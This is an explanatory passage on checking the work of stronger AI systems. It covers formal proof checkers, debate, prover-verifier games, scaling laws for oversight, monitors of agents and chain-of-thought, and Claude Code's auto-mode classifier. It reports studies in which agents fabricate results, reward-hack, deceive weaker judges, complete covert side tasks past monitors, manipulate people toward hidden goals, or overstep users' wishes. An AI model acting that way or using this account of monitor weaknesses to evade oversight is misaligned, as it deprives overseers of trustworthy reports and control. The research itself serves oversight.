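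*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the checker con-leche checked the whole exported proof, a file of nearly 62 gigabytes, in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Another checker, Nanoda, took about 28 minutes. The checkers worked from an inert export, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with them. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, which human experts review.

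On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run, according to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026).

Mathematicians could trust the theorem before they understood why it was true. Rubinstein's guide to the proof had reached 265 pages by 22 November, but it still depended on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove. This is encouraging for steering, because it shows that a checker can rely on work far beyond its own abilities, and even beyond those of the people who use it.

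Someone still had to confirm that the theorem was the Riemann hypothesis. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts about twenty lines that a person must read, including some related results. The main result is that, once the negative even numbers and the number 1 are excluded, ζ is zero only at complex numbers with real part ½. If the negative even numbers were not excluded, the statement would be false, because ζ is zero at −2.

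Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, recount that their first formal version of the Riemann hypothesis overlooked the second exception. In ordinary mathematics ζ has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so their construction assigns one. If that value had been 0, their "Riemann hypothesis" would have been trivially false. It is actually about −0.98, so the omission did no harm. Other mathematicians had noticed the problem by reading the statement, and no kernel could have detected it.

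Reading the statement can be a much bigger job. A Lean proof now exists for the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The same post covers 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code does not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

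Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, raise a different problem. When an AI system translates a written proof into Lean, it may change the argument so that Lean accepts it, in which case Lean's acceptance does not show that the written proof is correct. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The objection matters to someone who wants to rely on the written argument, but not to someone who only needs the theorem, as long as the formal statement is right.

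### Asking questions instead of reading a proof

Most of what people want from AI systems does not come with a formal proof. One alternative is an *interactive proof*, in which the checker asks unpredictable questions.

Suppose a colour-blind person holds two balls that look identical to them, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person puts the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the friend whether they were swapped. The friend can always tell if the colours differ, but otherwise has to guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. The colour-blind person can therefore become confident of a difference they cannot see, but only if the friend can't see the coin.

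In 1990 the computer scientist Adi Shamir proved that this approach lets a checker with little time verify the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an astronomical time. One example is working out which side wins a board game with perfect play, if the game has a limit on moves. However, the theorem only covers problems with an exact mathematical definition, and the prover may need an astronomical amount of computing to answer the checker's questions.

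*Debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, replaces the single prover with two equally capable AI systems that argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Suppose one debater says that 1,024 receipts add up to £50,000, and the other disputes it. The first must give a subtotal for each half, and the two must add up to £50,000. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal is also wrong, and the second debater picks it. They keep dividing the disputed half in the same way until, after ten rounds, one receipt remains. The judge looks at that receipt, having done ten additions instead of 1,023. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2026) shows more generally that a judge may need to inspect very little of a debate to reach the right verdict.

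The second debater wins here because it can add up each half and see which one is wrong. In the *obfuscated arguments problem*, an honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the false claim behind it. For example, a dishonest debater might break an easy question into 100 hard claims, one of which is false. If the honest debater challenges one at random, it will pick a true claim 99 times out of 100, and the judge will see the challenge fail.

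Researchers have proposed two main replies. *Doubly-efficient debate*, from 2023, ensures that the honest side needs only a feasible amount of computing, even if the dishonest side has exponentially more. In its simplest form, one debater writes out every step of a computation, and the other repeats the computation and points to the first step that differs. The judge then checks that step. The method requires a question that an honest debater can answer in a series of checkable steps. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the early guarantees as covering only limited classes of problems.

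*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) introduces *prover-estimator debate*, in which the second debater gives each claim a probability instead of having to find the flaw. The first debater then chooses one of these estimates and says whether it is too high or too low. If an argument has 100 independent claims and the second debater rates each as 99 per cent likely, the whole argument has only a 37 per cent chance of being right. To defend the argument, a dishonest first debater has to identify a bad estimate, which is difficult if it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

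The weakness is that small differences in the estimates can greatly affect the result. If each claim had a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, the same argument would have a 90 per cent chance. The method therefore assumes *stability*, meaning that the conclusion does not depend on such small differences. Without stability, a true argument may fail to convince the judge, but an honest estimator can still defeat a false one.

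*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can win honestly while pursuing a hidden objective, for instance by disclosing information in the transcript that it should have kept private.

### How accurate the judges are

In experiments, debate has helped some judges but not others. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the arguments, so guessing would be right half the time.

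| Judge | What the judge read | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One side only | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

People judged more accurately after a debate, but not after a single model argued for one answer. Their starting score was low partly because, by design, about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. After the debate, they were still wrong more than 40 per cent of the time. Letting a group decide by weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance, but most of the other AI judges also gained little or nothing.

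*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) comes closer to testing a checker that could not have done the work itself. On a set of logic puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash only 12.5 per cent. The stronger model proposed an answer, a second copy of it criticised or endorsed that answer, and the weaker model judged whether it was right. Adding the critic raised Gemini 3 Flash's macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, by 14 points.

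Three of the five model pairs tested improved by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judges approved fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Longer exchanges had no measurable benefit over a single critique. The explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs, but it suggests a simple test before relying on a critic, which is whether it can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can.

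Elasky and colleagues also report that earlier gains were clearest when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see, so some of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than from better checking. They add that debate becomes less successful as the gap in ability between the debaters and the judge grows.

Carro and colleagues credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton and colleagues, 2026) with the first evidence that training debaters leads to less reward hacking than the usual training on an AI judge's verdicts. But they also cite work in which debaters trained with a weaker judge became better at mathematics and also learned to exploit the judge, so having an opponent point out errors does not make a fallible judge as reliable as a kernel.

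### Training a model to write checkable solutions

A strong model can also learn to make its work easier to check. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with a *prover-verifier game*, using school mathematics problems with known answers. They trained a small verifier to predict whether a solution was correct, and a much larger prover to play two roles. They rewarded the prover in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. They then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

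Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. In Jiaxin Wen's study, by contrast, training on human approval made faulty programs harder to read. But people also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same process produced a model that was better at deceiving them. As Elasky and colleagues note, the game rewards clear reasoning rather than truth. It also depends on known answers, which a supervisor lacks when the planner's work is beyond its ability.

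### FormalJudge

An AI agent's behaviour is harder to check than a mathematics problem, because users state much of what they want in ordinary language. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to interpret the language and a program to check the logic. In its example, a user asks an agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel starting on the day of arrival if the traveller flies. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay from 15 March.

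1. A language model breaks the request into requirements and lists the facts needed to test them.
2. A program reads off facts such as prices and dates from the agent's records. The language model extracts those that need interpretation.
3. The language model writes the requirements as formulas: total cost ≤ budget, and, if there is a flight, check-in date ≥ arrival date.
4. A *solver*, a program that tests whether formulas hold, combines the results. The cost of $750 passes, but the check-in date is a day too early, so the solver rejects the booking.

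The solver ignores the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into approving the trip.

In FormalJudge, a model with 7 billion parameters correctly judged agents with 72 billion more than 90 per cent of the time, on a benchmark of agents that fabricate results instead of admitting failure. When language models judged directly, their accuracy fell from 78–85 per cent with the smallest agents to 62–71 per cent with the largest, while FormalJudge's stayed between 91 and 96 per cent. This is one of the better results for a small checker over a large planner, although the agents were not trying to defeat this method.

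The other benchmarks were harder. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, FormalJudge scored between 72 and 84 per cent on general safety, and between 64 and 82 per cent on tasks such as booking travel and ordering food. The 64 per cent was for the 72-billion-parameter agent, and was only five points better than asking Claude directly. A vote of three frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.5, determined the correct answers here. The scores therefore measure agreement with those models and may miss errors that they share.

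Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining mistakes to the language model, which sometimes misunderstood the request or extracted the wrong facts. Their own example contains such a mistake. The request was for a hotel starting *on* the day of arrival, but the formula also accepts any later date. An agent that left the traveller without a room for four nights would pass, and the solver's proof that it had satisfied the formula would be valid.

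### Requirements that nobody can state

A person who noticed the error could repair the formula by changing ≥ to =. Other requirements have no obvious formula. The host of the dinner party can ask for a nut-free menu that costs less than £100, and a small program could check both conditions against a shopping list. The host also wants the guests to feel welcome, but no list of facts can settle whether they did, and people who were there might disagree.

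The host could use stand-ins for the party's quality, such as whether everyone stayed until ten o'clock. These work while the planner is trying to give a good party. A planner indifferent to that goal could pass the check by hiding the guests' coats to keep them from leaving.

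## How oversight by weaker models changes as the capability gap grows

No formula can check whether the guests felt welcome, but a language model could read an account of the evening and flag the hidden coats. A model that watches another model's behaviour and flags what looks wrong is called a *monitor*. It can apply requirements that nobody has formalised, but it makes far more mistakes than a proof checker. The growth test for a monitor is how often it still catches misbehaviour as the model it watches becomes more capable.

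### Rating both sides

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which one model, the overseer, tries to stop another from getting away with something. They gave each model one skill rating as an overseer and another as the overseen, using the Elo system from chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

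where G is the overseer's rating and H is the overseen model's. Equal ratings give each side a 50 per cent chance. An overseer that is 200 points ahead wins about 76 per cent of the time, and one that is 400 points behind wins about 9 per cent.

The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. They expected skill in a game to rise with general ability between two plateaus. Players on the lower plateau are too weak to play at all, like toddlers at chess. Players on the upper plateau already play perfectly, like experts at noughts and crosses, so extra ability makes no difference.

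The idea was tested on a simple game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, because the opponent can only move to 17, 18, 19 or 20, and the player can reach 21 from any of those. The models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings followed the expected shape, apart from some irregularities among the weaker models. The ratings levelled off once the models had found the winning strategy.

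The upper plateau helps a small goal system, because if the system can reach perfect play at checking, further growth doesn't help the planner get past it. Between the plateaus, the effect of a growing gap depends on the slope, which is the number of points of game skill a model gains for each point of general ability. If the overseer and planner start level and the planner then gains 400 points of general ability, the overseer's chance of winning falls from 50 to 9 per cent with a slope of 1 and to 1 per cent with a slope of 2. With a slope of 0, it stays at 50 per cent.

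The slopes differed greatly between the four games:

| Game | The overseer's job | As models become more capable | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models have argued | Judges improve, debaters hardly change | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help the other villagers identify a secret killer | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Hidden code flaws | Detect a flaw planted in a program | Both sides improve, overseen models faster | 10.0% |
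| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Overseers improve, escaping AIs hardly change | 9.4% |

In Debate, the judge is right 51.7 per cent of the time, which is close to no oversight at all because tossing a coin would make it right half the time. Random play almost never wins the other games, so Debate's much higher score doesn't show that it is safer.

The result for hidden flaws is less alarming than its slopes suggest, because although more capable models produced working flaws more often, those flaws were no harder to detect. In the wargames, the escaping AI's ability made little difference, so the figure is probably low because weak overseers find the game hard against any opponent.

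### Overseeing in steps

In *nested oversight*, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues calculate the chance that the whole chain succeeds by multiplying the chances that each step succeeds. The estimates in the table already assume the best number of steps for each game.

Suppose both slopes are 1 and the final model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. The table shows the chance of success if the two still start with equal ratings in the game, and if the final model starts 400 points ahead.

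| Steps | Equal starting ratings | Final model 400 points ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% |
| 4 | 52% | 2% |

When the first overseer and the final model have equal game ratings, a two-step chain uses an intermediate model that is 200 points more capable than the first overseer. The intermediate model's game rating when overseen is 200 points below the first overseer's, so the first overseer succeeds 76 per cent of the time. The intermediate model has the same 200-point advantage over the final model, so the chance that both steps succeed is about 58 per cent (0.76 × 0.76). With four steps, each overseer has a 300-point advantage and succeeds 85 per cent of the time, but the chance that all four steps succeed is lower, at about 52 per cent.

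When the final model starts 400 points ahead, each of two overseers is 200 points behind the model it oversees and succeeds only 24 per cent of the time. Adding steps shrinks each overseer's disadvantage but never turns it into an advantage.

The second case is a fair game, because an overseer and an overseen model with the same general ability would have equal ratings. In the first case, the overseer would be rated 400 points above an equally capable opponent. With slopes of 1, nested oversight therefore helps only if the task already favours the overseer. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for such tasks, and for tasks where ability helps overseers more than it helps the models they watch.

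Even a 58 per cent success rate would be a poor safety record, and developers would have to repeat the process for each new generation of models. At that rate, the chance of succeeding twice in a row would be about one in three. At 99 per cent, the chance of succeeding every time would fall to a half after 69 repetitions.

### Weaknesses in the ratings

The 400-point gap is wider than any in the data, since the models' Arena ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025. In the game with hidden flaws, even the strongest models did not significantly exceed 50 per cent success against the weakest overseers. The estimate that overseers would succeed only 10 per cent of the time therefore depends on the fitted lines continuing well beyond the models tested.

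Arena ratings also measure ability imperfectly, since voters may prefer a friendly answer to a more capable one. This could distort the slopes, because each slope relates skill in a game to the Arena rating.

In all four games, Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive or resist. A model that has learned to pursue a rival goal may behave differently, and playing an escaping AI in a story is easier than actually escaping. The researchers would have preferred to train models to be adversarial, but they could not fine-tune many of the proprietary ones.

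Multiplying the chances for each step assumes that the steps are independent. The true chance of success is higher than the product if the same conditions make every step succeed or fail together, and lower if a fault that one overseer misses makes the next overseer worse. A more basic problem is that someone has to correct a model caught misbehaving before it can be trusted to oversee the next one, and none of the games includes that step.

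### Watching agents and conversations

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a test closer to real work. It gave AI agents an ordinary task, such as a programming exercise, and a side task they had to complete without alerting a monitor. METR told the monitor only about the ordinary task. It set each monitor's threshold to flag 5 per cent of runs that had no side task.

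A model's ability was measured by its *time horizon*, roughly how long humans take to do the tasks it can complete half the time. Monitors caught agents more often when the monitor was more capable, and less often when the agent was. When monitors could not read the agents' private reasoning, the ratio of the two time horizons was related to how often a side task went uncaught. This evidence suggests that a monitor that never improves will gradually catch a smaller share of side tasks as agents improve.

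METR's test used only six ordinary tasks and nine side tasks, and METR had not trained the agents or the monitors for it. Most agents made little effort to hide what they were doing, so the trend might be different for agents that were good at hiding it. Monitors also often noticed the unrelated activity but judged it harmless, so many failures had little to do with understanding.

The size of the gap mattered less in a study of manipulation. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, gave a model a hidden goal, such as persuading someone to hire the weaker of two candidates. A second model, the warden, read the conversation and could privately advise the person, but it could not block anything. The researchers kept the manipulator fixed and varied the warden, with another language model in the role of the person:

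| Warden | Manipulator achieved its goal |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Weak, no more capable than the model it protected | 13.5% |
| Medium | 12.8% |
| Strong, as capable as the manipulator | 10.8% |

The weak warden provided nearly nine-tenths of the strong one's benefit. With 120 human participants, a warden weaker than the manipulator cut the manipulator's success from 65.4 to 30.4 per cent. This may be partly because the warden only has to make the target suspicious, which doesn't require out-arguing anyone. Telling the target model in advance to be sceptical worked nearly as well as some of the wardens.

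By raising suspicion, a warden made people about 9 percentage points less likely to take good advice from an assistant with no hidden goal, and simulated targets about 15 points less likely. The manipulator never saw the warden's advice, so it had no particular reason to work around the warden. A planner that had trained against a warden for a long time might be better at getting around it.

### Nine monitors and a missing instruction

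A monitor may fail because it is less capable than the planner, lacks the necessary information, or doesn't know what to do with the information it has. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) separates these causes using a service that holds data for several customers. The monitor reads a reply to one customer and decides whether it contains another customer's data.

Sometimes nobody could tell. A reply that gives the wrong customer's address may look exactly like one that gives the right address. Xu expresses the limit as

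balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½TV

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaks the monitor blocks and the share of clean replies it approves, so guessing scores 50 per cent. TV, the *total variation distance*, measures how different leaks and clean replies look, from 0 if they look the same to 1 if they can always be told apart. Suppose 40 per cent of leaks contain the wrong kind of value, such as a blood type in place of an address, and the rest are indistinguishable from clean replies. Then TV is 0.4, and even the most capable monitor can't score above 70 per cent.

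When TV was 0, all nine language models that Xu tested scored at chance, the best possible score. When TV was 1, every leak contained the wrong kind of value, and a 20-line program scored 100 per cent, but the models averaged only 60.9 per cent and the best reached 70 per cent.

The shortfall showed no detectable relation to the monitors' capability. The rank correlation was 0.15 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), and chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong 71 per cent of the time. Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relation, and Xu withdrew an earlier claim that the shortfall was independent of capability.

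Xu then told the monitors what to compare by adding one sentence, which asked whether the value was of the right kind for the field requested. Across the seven models tested both with and without the sentence, it raised average accuracy from 58.9 to 83.8 per cent, closing 61 per cent of the gap. It made no difference when TV was 0, as the formula requires.

To detect leaks that look like clean replies, a monitor needs something else to compare them with. One option is to run the same request again after changing the other customers' data. If the answer changes, it must have depended on that data. Xu tested monitors with and without an explicit rule for making the comparison:

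| What the monitor had | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | 50.5% | 50.4%, imagining a second run |
| A real second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The correct value | 68.2% | 100% |

Asking the models to imagine the second run did not help, because they mostly repeated the value they had already seen. They needed both the evidence and the rule. This suggests that better evidence and clearer instructions may help a small goal system more than extra size would.

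The monitors still depend on someone knowing which part of the reply to check for leaks. A comparison limited to the requested field caught 99.7 per cent of leaks there but only 1.4 per cent of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Comparing the whole reply caught 90.4 per cent of the leaks elsewhere, but it also blocked 75.7 per cent of clean replies, because harmless wording varies from run to run. The leaks in this study were faults in a service, so Xu's results do not show how the monitors would perform against a planner that chose what to reveal.

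### Reading a stronger model's reasoning

The planner's chain of thought may contain some of the evidence a monitor needs. In control theory's terms, written reasoning can be part of the encoder, describing a complicated plan in words a weaker model can follow. In an early demonstration, OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) showed that GPT-4o could effectively monitor o3-mini, a stronger model, for reward hacking in programming tasks by reading its reasoning. This could work far better than monitoring only its actions and answers.

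METR also found that monitors caught GPT-5 more often when they could read its reasoning. This access made less difference with Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because METR had only summaries of its reasoning, or because monitors already caught the model so often.

Larger planners don't necessarily write reasoning that is harder to follow. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measured whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several frontier models scored highly on both. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tracked two small models through training and found only a weak and inconsistent relation between their capability and how well their reasoning could be monitored.

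In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggle to control what they write in their chains of thought, even when told they are being monitored. Larger models had more control, which suggests that monitoring could become less reliable as the planner grows, but control fell as models reasoned for longer. OpenAI judged that this control was unlikely to be a major risk for the time being.

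Other changes could make reasoning less useful to monitors. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that leaves out the relevant information, reasoning that includes it in a form others can't easily understand, and clear reasoning that the monitor misjudges. A better monitor might cope with the last two, but if the information is missing, extra capability cannot help, just as it could not help Xu's models at a TV of 0. *Monitorability Is Trainable* also warns that recent frontier models can do more without writing their reasoning down.

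*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports the first monitoring failures on tasks too hard for a model to do without reasoning. A task's difficulty alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the reasoning will stay informative, as researchers had hoped. Two earlier experiments on such tasks had found perfect or nearly perfect monitoring.

Training can make a model's reasoning harder or easier to monitor. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that badly specified rewards make reasoning harder to monitor, and lists training against a monitor among other threats. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training a model to write informative reasoning improved monitoring, even for models whose reasoning had already become less useful.

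Long tasks are a separate problem, because the monitor has to find the few decisions that matter in a record thousands of lines long. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) found that current models had much room to improve at this. Organising the record around the agent's behaviour and the evidence for it generally helped, but a monitor could find the right evidence and still misinterpret the decision.

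Training the monitor is another way to make up for its small size. *Training Deliberative Monitors for Black-Box Scheming Detection* describes a 27-billion-parameter open model trained to detect *scheming*, the covert pursuit of a goal the developers did not intend. It did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 frontier model that was given instructions but not trained for the task.

### A classifier in a coding tool

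Monitors are already part of commercial products. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked the user's permission before running commands or changing files. In *auto mode*, a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 makes many of these decisions instead. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, this classifier can supervise the larger Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks actions in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If that answer is to block, the classifier checks the action again, this time reasoning before it answers. The first stage alone would block 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, while the two together block 0.4 per cent.

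Like the solver in FormalJudge, the classifier doesn't use the agent's explanations. Its only inputs are the user's messages and the agent's commands. It was worse at catching actions the user had not authorised when it was also given the explanations and the results of earlier commands. Reading a planner's private reasoning can still help, because it can reveal a bad intention behind an innocent-looking action, but checking actions works even if the reasoning is misleading.

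The full classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. Nearly all such cases involve a cooperative planner that is too eager to help, and Anthropic tuned the classifier for overeagerness and honest mistakes.

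People are not necessarily better at this job. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, and that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested. According to a write-up by Hyrax, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 937. The testers' block rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's stayed the same.

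A separate stress test gave a much worse result. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios that varied how clearly the user stated the request, how much the agent's actions could affect, and how risky the setting was. Auto mode failed to stop 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped (81 per cent). The scenarios deliberately included vague requests, so they don't show how often auto mode fails in ordinary use. The agent was Sonnet 4.6, the same model that runs the classifier, so a capability gap cannot explain the misses.
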